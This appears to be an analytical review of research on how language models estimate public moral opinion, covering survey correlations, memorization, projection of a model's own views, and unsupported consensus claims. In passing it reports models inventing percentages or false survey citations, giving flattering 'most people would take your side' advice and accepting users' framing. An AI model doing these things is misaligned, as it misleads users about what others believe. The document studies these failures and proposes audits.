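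The paper's abstract gives the correlation for violence and dishonesty in poorer countries as 0.16, but the analysis supports −0.16. The main text reports a negative correlation, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.03. The other results also support the negative figure. Because the scores are standardized, the overall correlation should be close to a weighted average of the correlations for the two groups of issues. Averaging 0.58 for the 158 personal-sexual scores and −0.16 for the 208 violent-dishonest scores gives 0.16, which matches the overall figure for poorer countries. Using +0.16 instead would give 0.34.

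The true correlation may not be below zero. The confidence interval is calculated as if the 208 scores were independent, but they come from only 21 countries, and a country that is lenient about theft is usually lenient about bribery too. With 21 independent observations, the interval would run from about −0.55 to 0.29. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4's estimates did not help rank poorer countries on these issues.

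### Poor rankings, small errors

A model can rank countries badly on an issue and still describe each of them fairly accurately. Mohammadi and colleagues report average errors by topic on a scale from −1 to 1. Leaving aside the doubtful figures for violence, their three best models had an average error of about 0.21 on five kinds of dishonesty (bribery, theft, tax-cheating, benefits fraud and fare-dodging) and 0.27 on the eight personal-sexual issues. The weaker models also had larger errors on the personal-sexual issues than on dishonesty.

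Models can easily achieve small errors on dishonesty because most people condemn it. If a model reported near-total condemnation of bribery in every country, its estimates would have small errors but no correlation with the actual differences between countries. It would probably be right that most people in a given country think bribery is wrong, but it couldn't show whether they tolerate bribery more than people in neighboring countries do.

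The risk is reversed for homosexuality and abortion, because a model can rank countries well and still overestimate acceptance in all of them. In the data that Daryani and colleagues published for four 2026 models, the average estimate for the acceptability of homosexuality was 4.32 out of 10, compared with 3.58 in surveys. For abortion it was 4.14, compared with 3.23. The comparison is rough because the model and survey averages weight countries and years differently. But the overestimates fit the finding in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that models underestimate concern for purity, the moral value closest to sexual morality. Opinion on these issues is divided in many countries, so an error of nearly a point could make a model report that a majority accepts homosexuality or abortion when only a minority does.

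### Was GPT-4 remembering the survey?

World Values Survey results are widely available online, so GPT-4 might have recalled them instead of estimating what people in each country think. Strimling and colleagues dismiss this worry because GPT-4's estimates did not correlate perfectly with the survey on any issue.

That argument rules out only complete recall. Suppose a model remembers the exact figures for a share *f* of countries and guesses the rest, and that its guesses have a correlation of *g* with the truth and the right average and spread. The overall correlation is then

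*r* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*g*

A model could reach the 0.90 correlation for homosexuality by recalling the survey results perfectly for half the countries and guessing the rest, if its guesses were accurate enough to give a correlation of 0.8. A model that remembered an earlier round of the survey would also have a correlation below 1.

The factor analysis is much better evidence. If GPT-4 had been reproducing the survey's tables for all 18 issues, its estimates would have shown the same two factors as the survey, and a correlation of −0.86 between its two averages would have been very unlikely. So GPT-4 was mostly not recalling the results for violence and dishonesty. For homosexuality and abortion, which journalists write about far more often, the data fit either explanation, or a mixture of both.

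Newer models don't seem to reproduce the survey tables from memory either. When Daryani and colleagues added the year of the latest survey to the prompt, the estimates hardly improved, though a model already describing the present would have had little to correct. A test on six countries where a shift in values had reversed gives stronger evidence. Four models traced each country's values over time, and only four of the 24 attempts showed the reversal at half its actual size or more. A model reciting memorized tables would have reproduced it every time. Daryani and colleagues caution that the models may contain information that a simple prompt doesn't bring out.

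A better test would use countries that don't fit the liberal-to-conservative pattern. Most Swedes, for example, condemn marijuana, which their liberal views on abortion wouldn't suggest. If a model got such exceptions right in a survey published after its training ended, its answers would reflect specific information about the country that couldn't have come from the survey's tables.

### No replication on newer models

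The single line was found with GPT-4 in October 2023, and no study appears to have repeated this analysis with models from 2025 or 2026. Daryani and colleagues did not ask about dishonesty or violence.

Models also oversimplify opinion when they simulate survey respondents. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 models answer 52 attitude questions as Americans with various demographic traits, then compared the answers with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. A single dimension explained more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones, and the simulated answers lacked some of the secondary patterns in real opinion.

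*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports the same for newer models, using the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a set of answers varies in:

PR = (Σ *λ*ₖ)² ÷ Σ *λ*ₖ²

Each *λ*ₖ is the variance in one direction, so equal variance in five directions gives a ratio of 5. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.31 for GPT-5 mini and 5.03 for a Gemini model. However, both of these studies used emulation rather than direct estimates.

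Eriksson and colleagues asked 2026 models for direct estimates, but about manners. GPT-5's advantage on vulgar behaviors remained after the researchers accounted for how much societies differ on each behavior. How inconsiderate people found a behavior mattered less. This resembles GPT-4's better results on sex than on harm to others, but it can't show whether newer models still portray sexually conservative countries as tolerant of bribery and violence. Testing that would take only 1,134 estimates per model, one for each issue in each country.

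## Do models mistake their own moral views for the majority's?

Four 2026 models estimated that people find homosexuality and abortion more acceptable than surveys show. One possible cause is projection, in which a model's own answer influences its estimate of what others believe. For example, answering that abortion is acceptable could raise a model's estimate of how many people agree. To check for projection, researchers need to compare the models' own answers with their estimates.

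### Whose views do models' own answers resemble?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew's American surveys on topics from abortion to automation. They asked nine models the questions without mentioning anyone else's opinion, and converted the probabilities each model gave the answer letters into percentages. They scored how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using a measure based on the Wasserstein distance. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

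The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models. Davinci is a base model, while text-davinci-003 had further training on human ratings.

| Group of Americans | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model matched liberals best, but it matched every group, including liberals, worse than the base model did. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, whereas even people who share an ideology disagree with one another. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Despite its liberal lean, its answers on religion were closer to conservatives'.

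Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models give the answer letters nearly equal probabilities, which don't favor any ideology, so the base model's apparent moderation may be weak evidence of moderate views.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one model, made by Anthropic, and found that its own answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

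Newer models still lean the same way. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated the OpinionQA test on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and found scores of 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), eight models took part in role-played political scenarios, scored from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much that this wasn't significantly different from zero. (The paper also gives −22.7 for Grok, but only the smaller figure fits its significance test.)

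These tests are mostly about politics, but Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked moral questions in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models the 19 World Values Survey items on what can be justified and a 36-item questionnaire on moral values, then compared the answers with those of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

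Part of this result could come from the human data. On the moral values questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. That could happen if the Chinese respondents answered more erratically, which would make any model seem less similar to them. But the gap in similarity favoring Americans was larger for every model than for the Chinese average, so erratic answers can't explain all of the result.

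Haslett and colleagues also rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to have the same average. Their comparison therefore shows which acts a model treats as more justifiable than others, but not whether the model is more permissive than people overall.

### Why a liberal answer doesn't make a report wrong

Models sometimes distinguish their own answers from other people's. A model can answer that homosexuality is morally acceptable and also correctly report that 96% of Nigerians told Pew it is unacceptable. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it.

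A model can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much the public disagrees with it. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model added that most Russians would see such sex as unacceptable. Only about 31% of Russians had called it unacceptable, the same share as in the United States.

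A model's error can match its political lean without being caused by it. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. Many models estimated that 60% to 80% or more of Americans viewed Kamala Harris favorably, when polls showed a nearly even split. This could be because liberal models assume that everyone agrees with them, but the paper cautions that the models may only be reproducing skewed training data. If news and online discussion made Harris seem more popular than she was, a model with no political preference would make the same mistake.

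### The false consensus effect in people

Psychologists have studied projection in people for almost a century. In 1931, Katz and Allport noticed that the more a student admitted to cheating on an exam, the more that student expected others to have cheated.

The best-known experiments, published by Ross, Greene and House in 1977, involved 504 Stanford undergraduates. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the studies to test AI systems, 320 of the students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in teams of three who share a grade. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would pick each option and said which they would pick themselves.

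Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári report in *False Consensus Effect* that in all four stories, students who chose an option gave higher estimates of its popularity than students who didn't. They add that a 1985 review of 115 tests found the effect to be moderate in size.

The false consensus effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, and doesn't require anyone to overestimate. Suppose 70% of students would write the paper alone. If those students guess that 65% would, and the others guess 45%, the false consensus effect is 20 points, even though both groups guessed too low.

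The word "false" is also disputed. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that a person's own choice is legitimate evidence about other people. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the argument with an urn of colored chips. Someone who draws a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who draws another color.

The size of the reasonable difference depends on what else a person knows. Suppose that every possible share of blue chips is equally likely at first. After drawing one blue chip, the best estimate of the share is two-thirds, and after drawing one of another color it is one-third. Now suppose that both people have also seen the same *n* other chips. Their estimates should then differ by only

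1 ÷ (*n* + 3)

With 20 other chips, that is about 4 percentage points. With a thousand, it is a tenth of a point.

Krueger and Clement therefore looked for projection beyond what this argument can justify. They had 122 students say whether they agreed with each of 40 personality statements, and then estimate how many people in general would agree. They compared these estimates with the true shares, which were known from earlier research. Students tended to overestimate agreement with statements they agreed with, relative to the others, though the average correlation between a student's answers and errors was weak (0.16). Warning students about the bias didn't remove it, and neither did showing them the true share after every estimate.

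Dawes's defense is much weaker for a language model than for a student. A model has seen an enormous amount of other people's writing, so its own answer should add almost no information about what others believe. Developers also deliberately shape that answer in post-training, so it isn't a random draw from the population. If a company trains a model to avoid condemning gambling, the model's answer reflects the company's choice and is very weak evidence of how many Americans condemn gambling.

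### Telling a model what it chose

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on the four Stanford stories. Each model played the part of 40 undergraduates, half Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women.

The original design needs people who choose differently, but the models' characters rarely did. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, all 40 characters made the same choice, so Choi and colleagues assigned the choices instead. They told each character that it had picked one option, asked what percentage of people would agree, then repeated this with the other option.

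Each cell of the table gives the average estimate of how many people would choose the story's first option, when that option was the assigned choice and when it wasn't.

| Story and first option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper: work alone | 60.0 / 59.7 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 60.3 / 49.0 | 60.9 / 60.0 |
| Supermarket: sign a release | 60.3 / 52.0 | 61.0 / 35.5 | 70.0 / 69.0 | 76.3 / 35.8 |
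| Traffic ticket: pay the fine | 62.5 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 | 65.8 / 56.5 |
| Space program: vote for it | 60.0 / 40.0 | 60.0 / 50.9 | 61.3 / 43.5 | 42.9 / 39.6 |

When told that it had signed the release, Claude estimated that 61% of people would sign it. When told that it had refused, it estimated 35.5%. In the traffic ticket case, the assigned choice made no difference to Claude's or Llama's estimates. The gap averages about 11 points over all 16 cases and is never negative.

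Some of the gaps may come from models giving a stock answer. Claude's 60 and 40 on the term paper mean that it put agreement at 60% whichever option it was supposed to have chosen. GPT-4 did the same on the space program. A model that answers "about 60% would agree with me" either way will show a gap of exactly 20 points, whatever the story.

The gaps also changed when the researchers had the models reason at greater length about the supermarket story. Claude's gap shrank from 25 points to 2, while GPT-4's grew from 8 to about 25.

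Among the Stanford students, a third factor, such as a bad experience with group work, could have affected both a student's choice and the student's estimate. Choi and colleagues changed only the assigned choice, so it must have caused the difference. But this shows that a model's estimate responds to being told what it chose, which users don't normally do before asking a chatbot how many Americans condemn gambling. It doesn't show that the estimate responds to the model's own answer.

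The stories also have little to do with morality, and all four models date from 2024 or earlier. The significance tests treat the 40 characters as separate participants, although each is the same model, at temperature zero, with a different name and a few other details changed. So although most of the gaps are highly significant, this is little evidence that they would appear with other stories.

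Another problem is that the models had probably encountered the original experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that this can greatly affect the results of conformity tests, in which a model answers after several others have given the same wrong answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with the others when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt said that the task was a replication of Asch's conformity experiment. Choi and colleagues used the Stanford stories, so their models could have been reproducing a textbook result.

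Bose also tried to test the false consensus effect without assigning choices, by comparing a model's estimates with the choices of other runs of the same model. The result was the reverse of the human one, with estimates 4 to 19 points too low. But if a model makes the same choice in 95 runs out of 100 and estimates 70% agreement, its estimate is too low for its own runs but may be accurate for people. Bose treats the result as an artifact and concludes that the test needs outside data on a real population. Surveys provide such data for moral questions.

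### A direct test

Researchers could look for projection in moral reports by asking a model two questions about each of many acts: whether the act is wrong, and what share of a population thinks so. They would then fit a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the model's estimates:

*mᵢ* = *a* + *b* *sᵢ* + *c* *oᵢ* + *eᵢ*

Here *mᵢ* is the model's estimate of the percentage of people who call act *i* wrong, and *sᵢ* is the survey's percentage. The model's own answer, *oᵢ*, is the percentage of repeated runs in which it calls the act wrong. The constant *a* captures errors that are the same for every act, and *eᵢ* is whatever remains unexplained.

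If the weight *c* is positive, the model gives higher estimates for acts it condemns than for equally unpopular acts it doesn't, which indicates projection. If *c* is zero, the model's own answer doesn't help predict its estimates once the survey result is known.

The next table applies this to six acts and two models, all invented. Both models condemn the same three acts.

| Act | Survey: wrong (%) | Both models' own answer: wrong (%) | Model A's estimate (%) | Model B's estimate (%) |
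|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 45 | 100 | 55 | 35 |
| 5 | 55 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 55 | 100 | 65 | 45 |

Model A's estimates fit the equation *m* = −10 + *s* + 0.2*o*. Its estimate of how many people condemn an act is 20 points higher when the model also condemns it, so the model projects its own view onto others. Model B's estimates fit *m* = −10 + *s*, which gives no weight to its own answer. Both models are off by 10 points on every act, and both put two acts on the wrong side of 50%, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't distinguish them.

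The difference affects how the errors can be corrected. Adding 10 points to every estimate would make all of Model B's estimates correct. It would also correct Model A's estimates for the three acts that Model A doesn't condemn, but it would double the error on the three that it does.

Krueger and Clement's method of correlating own answers with errors is simpler, but it can indicate projection when there is none. Some models exaggerate how much more people condemn one act than another, as GPT-5 did with everyday manners. Such a model overestimates condemnation of widely condemned acts compared with other acts. If it also condemns the acts that most people condemn, its errors will correlate with its own answers even without projection. The regression avoids this by letting *b* differ from 1.

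### What could go wrong with the test

The regression works only if the model often disagrees with the public. Models' own ratings of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios had correlations of 0.93 to 0.97 with Americans' ratings. When two predictors have a correlation of *r*, the uncertainty in each one's weight is larger by a factor of

1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

The factor for those scenarios is between 2.7 and 4.1. Acts such as gambling and abortion would be more informative than acts that nearly everyone judges alike.

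Adding countries helps less than the number of new data points would suggest, because the model's own answers stay the same. Pew's 2025 survey provides more than 200 combinations of country and behavior, but it covers only nine behaviors, and a model has just one answer of its own for each. If a model overestimated acceptance of homosexuality everywhere for some unrelated reason, the regression could wrongly attribute the error to the model's own answer. A better design would compare many models on the same act, as Ross and colleagues compared many students on the same story. If the models that condemn gambling also give higher estimates of how many Americans condemn it, the difference can't come from anything about gambling that affects all the models equally.

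Five of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested refused to give their own answer to some World Values Survey items, such as abortion, in all 20 attempts. The test would therefore lack answers about some of the most contested acts, where they would be most useful.

Krueger and Clement describe an earlier experiment in which people projected onto the general public and onto their own sex, but not onto groups they didn't belong to. If models behave similarly, a test with questions only about Nigerians or Russians could miss projection onto "most people".

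The hardest problem is that a positive *c* doesn't prove that a model's own answer causes its estimate, because both could come from the same training text. If most of what a model learned about abortion came from people who accept it, the model could answer that abortion is acceptable and also overestimate how many people agree, without either answer influencing the other.

### Has anyone run it?

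No published study appears to have run this regression on moral questions. The closest is the commonsense study by Nguyen and colleagues, who scored models on both their own views and their predictions of the majority's. On average, a model's two answers differed for only about 10% of the statements, mostly sayings.

That is fewer than accuracy would require. The average model scored 72%, and most models' own answers matched the majority about as often as their predictions did. A typical model was therefore in the minority on roughly 28% of statements. Because the two success rates were about equal, its predictions must have been right about as often as wrong when they differed from its own answers, or on about 5% of statements each. So the typical model recognized that it was in the minority on only 5 of every 28 such statements, and on the other 23 it attributed its own view to most people.

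Much of this apparently strong projection may have other causes. Many of the statements are factual, and people who believe a fact normally expect others to believe it too. A model that generally tends to say "yes" would also give the same answer to both questions, and some of the majorities arose by chance.

When GPT-5.4 role-played Singaporeans, its answers were too accepting of divorce and too strict about theft and bribery. GPT-4o mini's own answers in Vicario and colleagues' study showed a similar pattern, so the role-played answers may reflect GPT-5.4's own views. But this comparison involves two different models, and a model's own views can influence its answers more easily in role-play than when it is asked directly for a percentage.

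### Inferring the majority from what people say openly

A model could misjudge the majority without projecting its own views onto it, by treating what people say in public as a fair sample of what they believe. The two explanations predict different errors whenever public statements differ from the model's own answer.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, studied this in groups of AI agents, where each agent is a copy of a model playing one group member. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy or social norm, such as a neighborhood ban on gas-powered leaf blowers. YS gave 16 of them (80%) reasons to oppose it privately and told them to try to fit in. Most of these agents avoided voicing opposition in the discussion. YS then asked them privately what percentage of the group opposed the policy.

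The table gives the results for the three models that answered this question. The share openly opposed is a rough calculation from YS's figures for how many dissenting agents conformed.

| Model | Openly opposed (%) | Estimated to oppose privately (%) | Actually opposed privately (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 66 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 49 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 5 | 42 | 80 |

Agents that opposed the policy underestimated how many others opposed it. If they had mainly been projecting their own views, they would have been more likely to overestimate the number. The estimates were also lowest where the fewest agents had spoken up, as expected if the models were relying on the discussion.

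But the figures don't rule out projection. All three estimates are 37 to 39 points higher than the share of agents that openly opposed the policy. The agents may have reasonably assumed that others were hiding their views, or they may have given higher estimates because they had been assigned to oppose the policy themselves. Asking the four supporters in each group for estimates would help distinguish these explanations. If supporters who had read the same discussion gave lower estimates of opposition than dissenters did, that would be a false consensus effect.

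Kimi's figure is also doubtful. YS reports that only 0.1% of its agents gave an estimate below 50%, which is impossible if the average was 42%.

The design itself makes underestimates likely, because the dissenting agents' instructions described why most of the group seemed to support the policy. This gave the agents a reason to give a low estimate before anyone spoke. YS showed that removing the description barely changed how often agents conformed, but doesn't report how it affected their estimates. The experiment also assigned the agents' private views, so it can't show how a model's usual moral answers affect its reports.

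*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal et al., 2026) found similar errors in workplace and regulatory decisions. Agents first decided each case alone, then read comments that hinted at a wrong decision, and finally judged what most of the other agents privately thought. Three Gemini models got this wrong 67% to 77% of the time. However, the researchers had scripted the comments instead of using the agents' own, so a model that took them as evidence of the group's views was making a reasonable inference from misleading material.

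Training text resembles these discussions in that it contains what people chose to say openly, although neither experiment is about public opinion in a country. Someone with an unpopular moral view may keep quiet about it, while religious leaders, officials and activists write a great deal. Durmus and colleagues' Russian example fits this explanation better than projection. The model's explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which are prominent in public discussion of Russia. The answer it gave for Russians was also far stricter than its own.

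For American opinion on abortion or homosexuality, the two explanations may predict the same error, so observing more errors won't separate them, but changing a model's own answers could. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, further training on right-leaning material cut GPT-4.1's lean toward Democrats from 0.047 to 0.008, while left-leaning material raised it to 0.072. Researchers could ask each version of the model what share of Americans call abortion wrong. If its estimates moved with its own answers, that would be much better evidence of projection than a correlation alone, provided that the added material said nothing about what other people believe.

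## When do AI answers claim a moral consensus without evidence?

Most of the studies described so far asked models for percentages, ratings or verdicts. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to stop lending money to their brother usually wants advice. The reply may still include an unrequested claim about what other people think, such as "most people would agree that you've done enough". The user can't tell from that sentence whether the model had any evidence for it.

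### Five kinds of claim

Unsupported claims of consensus come in several forms, and each needs a different check. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified majority | "Most people agree that gambling is wrong." | No population |
| Consensus with no subject | "Gambling is widely considered immoral." | No population and no threshold |
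| Expert agreement | "Ethicists agree that gambling is wrong." | Polls of the public don't cover ethicists |
| Invented percentage | "About 45% of Americans think gambling is wrong." | Looks just like a remembered figure |
| False citation | "Pew found that most Americans think gambling is wrong." | The survey may not exist, or may have a different result |

"Widely considered" is the hardest wording to prove wrong. It clearly fits Indonesia, where 89% of adults condemn gambling. But someone could also defend it for the United States, where the 29% of adults who condemn gambling number in the tens of millions, even though many readers would take the phrase to mean a majority.

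An invented percentage may be a decent estimate, but the reader can't tell it from a poll result. The model could avoid this problem by saying "Perhaps 30%, but I haven't looked it up."

A model can also cite a real survey for something the survey didn't find. It might have learned the false result from a news article that misreported the survey, as Hotspots Magazine misreported Pew's figures on homosexuality.

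### What the nearest evidence covers

No published study appears to have measured how often models' moral answers claim a consensus, or how many of those claims have evidence behind them. An audit would have to ask a model ordinary moral questions without mentioning public opinion, extract every claim about what people believe, and check each one. It should report separately how often answers contain such claims and how often the claims fail the check, because a model that rarely makes them but is usually wrong needs a different correction from one that makes them constantly and is usually right. If about 20% of the claims failed, researchers would need to check roughly 700 to estimate the failure rate to within three percentage points.

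There is some evidence on separate parts of the problem. Kalai and colleagues' birthday test shows that models can state invented facts without hedging, but it doesn't measure how often they do so about moral opinion.

Confident wording doesn't help a reader identify the bad claims. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model rewarded in training for the quality of its moral arguments. Afterward, the model committed to verdicts more readily, and reordering changed them less often. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and did worse on a benchmark that scores models on the morals of fables. It had learned to argue for any of five ethical frameworks in the same confident tone.

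That experiment tested verdicts rather than claims about other people, and a fable can have more than one reasonable moral. Still, it is a reason not to treat consistency as proof of accuracy. A model could say "most people agree" every time someone asks and still be wrong.

### Dilemmas that divide people

The most detailed evidence on how models answer contested moral questions comes from everyday dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with those of users of r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong.

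Models are trained on a lot of Reddit text and tend to favor the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's typical framing, then asked it three times whether the retelling still looked like a forum post. They kept only the 7.2% of posts for which it answered no every time. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 per dilemma.

Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, answering "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The score was the difference between the share of people and the share of model runs that chose "acceptable" (the total variation distance for a question with two options). *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), the study's preprint, gives average distances from 0.23 for OpenAI's o1 to 0.34 for DBRX Instruct, an open model. Mixing the answers of several models reduced the distance to 0.22.

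The models matched people well on dilemmas where at least 90% of commenters agreed. The match worsened as agreement fell, and on the most evenly divided dilemmas the distance was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture.

This doesn't mean that the models were worse at identifying the majority's verdict on divided questions. Let *c* be the share of people who chose the more common verdict. A model that gave that verdict every time would have a distance of

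1 − *c*

which is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. Even a model that always sided with the majority would therefore produce the pattern that Russo and colleagues found. What the result does show is that the models leaned heavily to one side where people were split. They weren't completely one-sided, since 0.34 is less than 0.45.

The models also justified their verdicts with fewer values. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories, such as honesty and freedom. The models' ten most common categories made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten categories appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

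Part of that contrast may arise because many commenters with different styles and concerns wrote the human explanations, while ten models, all prompted for a concise rationale, wrote the others. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice also gets an answer from just one writer. If the reply treats a family quarrel as a matter of autonomy, the user may never see the considerations that led other people to the opposite verdict.

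These results don't directly measure false claims of consensus, because the models gave their own answers and weren't asked what Reddit users thought. A model could call an act acceptable in all 32 runs and still correctly report that people are divided, unless its own answer biases its report. The human verdicts come from English-speaking Reddit users who chose to comment and could read one another's comments first, so they aren't equivalent to a survey.

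Russo and colleagues made the answers less one-sided by giving the model a different set of values for each run, drawn at random according to how often people mention them on the topic. The average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas. For the most divided dilemmas, they report that it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. The 0.05 looks too good, because even a model with exactly the right probabilities would typically miss an even split by about 0.07 in 32 runs.

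Each user sees only one run, though, so a model that matched the split over many runs would give different users opposite verdicts. The researchers therefore tested single replies that combined several sets of values. One hundred participants compared these replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. They rated the combined replies as clearly more pluralistic and preferred them in 51.6% of the comparisons (about 258 of 500), which is close enough to a tie that the preference could be chance. At least in this experiment, showing people that a question is disputed didn't make the answer less useful or clear to them.

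### Why contested questions matter most

A claim of consensus does little harm where people do agree, but on contested questions it can mislead a large part of the population. If 55% of a country condemns an act and everyone reads in a model's answers that the condemnation is nearly universal, the other 45% may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone shares their view.

People are also more likely to want advice on such questions. As Russo and colleagues point out, most people don't need a chatbot to tell them that stealing candy from a toddler is wrong.

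A false claim of consensus could affect what people do as well as what they believe about others. *Consistency Is Not Validity* cites research in which flattering advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, and "most people would take your side" is flattering advice. But the claim of consensus may add little to the advice's influence. In the experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced participants' judgments whether or not it came with an argument.

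An unsupported claim of consensus may be more dangerous on an obscure moral question than on a famous controversy. In the Ipsos survey, Americans' average guess about disapproval of abortion was almost exactly right, so many of them would notice if a chatbot described the question as settled. But pollsters don't ask the country whether people should pay for a brother's graduate school, so a user who reads that most people would refuse has no survey or public debate to check that against.

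### How to check a claim

When a relevant survey exists, anyone can check a claim of consensus in five steps:

1. **Extract the claim.** Rewrite it as a statement that more than some share *θ* of a population holds a view. For "most", *θ* is 50%.
2. **Fix the population and the date.** If the answer names neither, test the readings a user would be likely to adopt.
3. **Find a matching survey item.** It must cover the same act and population at about the same time, and offer an answer that expresses the claimed view.
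4. **Compare.** Let *s* be the survey's share and *m* its margin of error.
5. **Label the claim.** It is supported if *s* − *m* > *θ* and contradicted if *s* + *m* < *θ*. If the result falls between the two, or there is no matching item, it is uncheckable.

The second step often changes the label, because answers about morality tend to mention broad groups. "Christians believe abortion is wrong" is true of most Christians in the United States and in the African and Latin American countries that Pew surveyed. Evans and colleagues report that in Europe, the share of Christians who agree ranges from 40% in Spain to 7% in Sweden. Dates matter most when opinion is close to the threshold. The Death Penalty Information Center reports that the share of Americans who find the death penalty morally acceptable fell by four points in a single year, to 52%, so another fall of that size would bring it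 below half.

Three sentences that a chatbot might produce show how the labels work.

Survey evidence supports the claim "Most Americans think it is wrong for a married person to have an affair". In Pew's March 2025 survey, 90% of US adults chose "morally wrong" for this item, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Even the low end of that range, 88.1%, is far above 50%.

A May 2025 survey published by Evans and Corichi contradicts the claim that "most Americans believe that spanking children is wrong." In the survey, 23% called spanking morally wrong, 36% called it acceptable and 39% said it was not a moral issue, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The claim is also false within each major party, since 35% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans called spanking morally wrong. The survey also contradicts the opposite claim, that most Americans find spanking morally acceptable. Someone may think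 spanking is a bad idea without calling it immoral, so testing the claim that "most Americans disapprove of spanking" would require a different survey question.

The claim "Most Kenyans think IVF is morally acceptable" is uncheckable with Pew's data. Pew asked Americans about in vitro fertilization, but it wasn't one of the nine behaviors in the 25-country survey. Using a related question instead would make the answer depend on which one the checker picked, since 28% of Kenyans call contraception unacceptable and 81% call abortion unacceptable. Another pollster may have asked Kenyans about IVF, so the "uncheckable" label should name the surveys the checker searched.

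A model can earn the label "supported" by luck, without any evidence. Pew Research Center published results for 224 combinations of country and behavior for 2025. With a three-point margin applied throughout, a majority calls the behavior unacceptable in 75 of them, a majority doesn't in 130, and 19 are too close to call. A model with no information about any country would earn the label 58% of the time if it always wrote "most people there don't think it's wrong". An audit should use that figure as its baseline instead of zero.

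### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that bear on claims of consensus, though mostly as part of general guidance on honesty and contested topics.

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells models to answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes. OpenAI lists the answer "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation.

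That violation is also an unsupported claim about opinion, because it implies a disagreement that probably doesn't exist. The same procedure can catch claims like "Most Americans are divided on whether contraception is wrong," which would be misleading because only 8% call it morally wrong.

OpenAI's criterion depends on whether an opposing view is valid, not on how many people hold it. A model could therefore follow it without knowing anything about public opinion, but it would have to judge that validity for itself.

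When a model invents a majority, the problem fits better under OpenAI's instruction to be forthright about knowledge and confidence, and to clarify uncertainty where needed, than under its rule against lying. That rule covers "intentionally untrue statements" and deliberate omissions, so an invented majority doesn't clearly break it. OpenAI allows a model to make up government statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true, whereas someone who asks for moral advice expects a percentage to be real.

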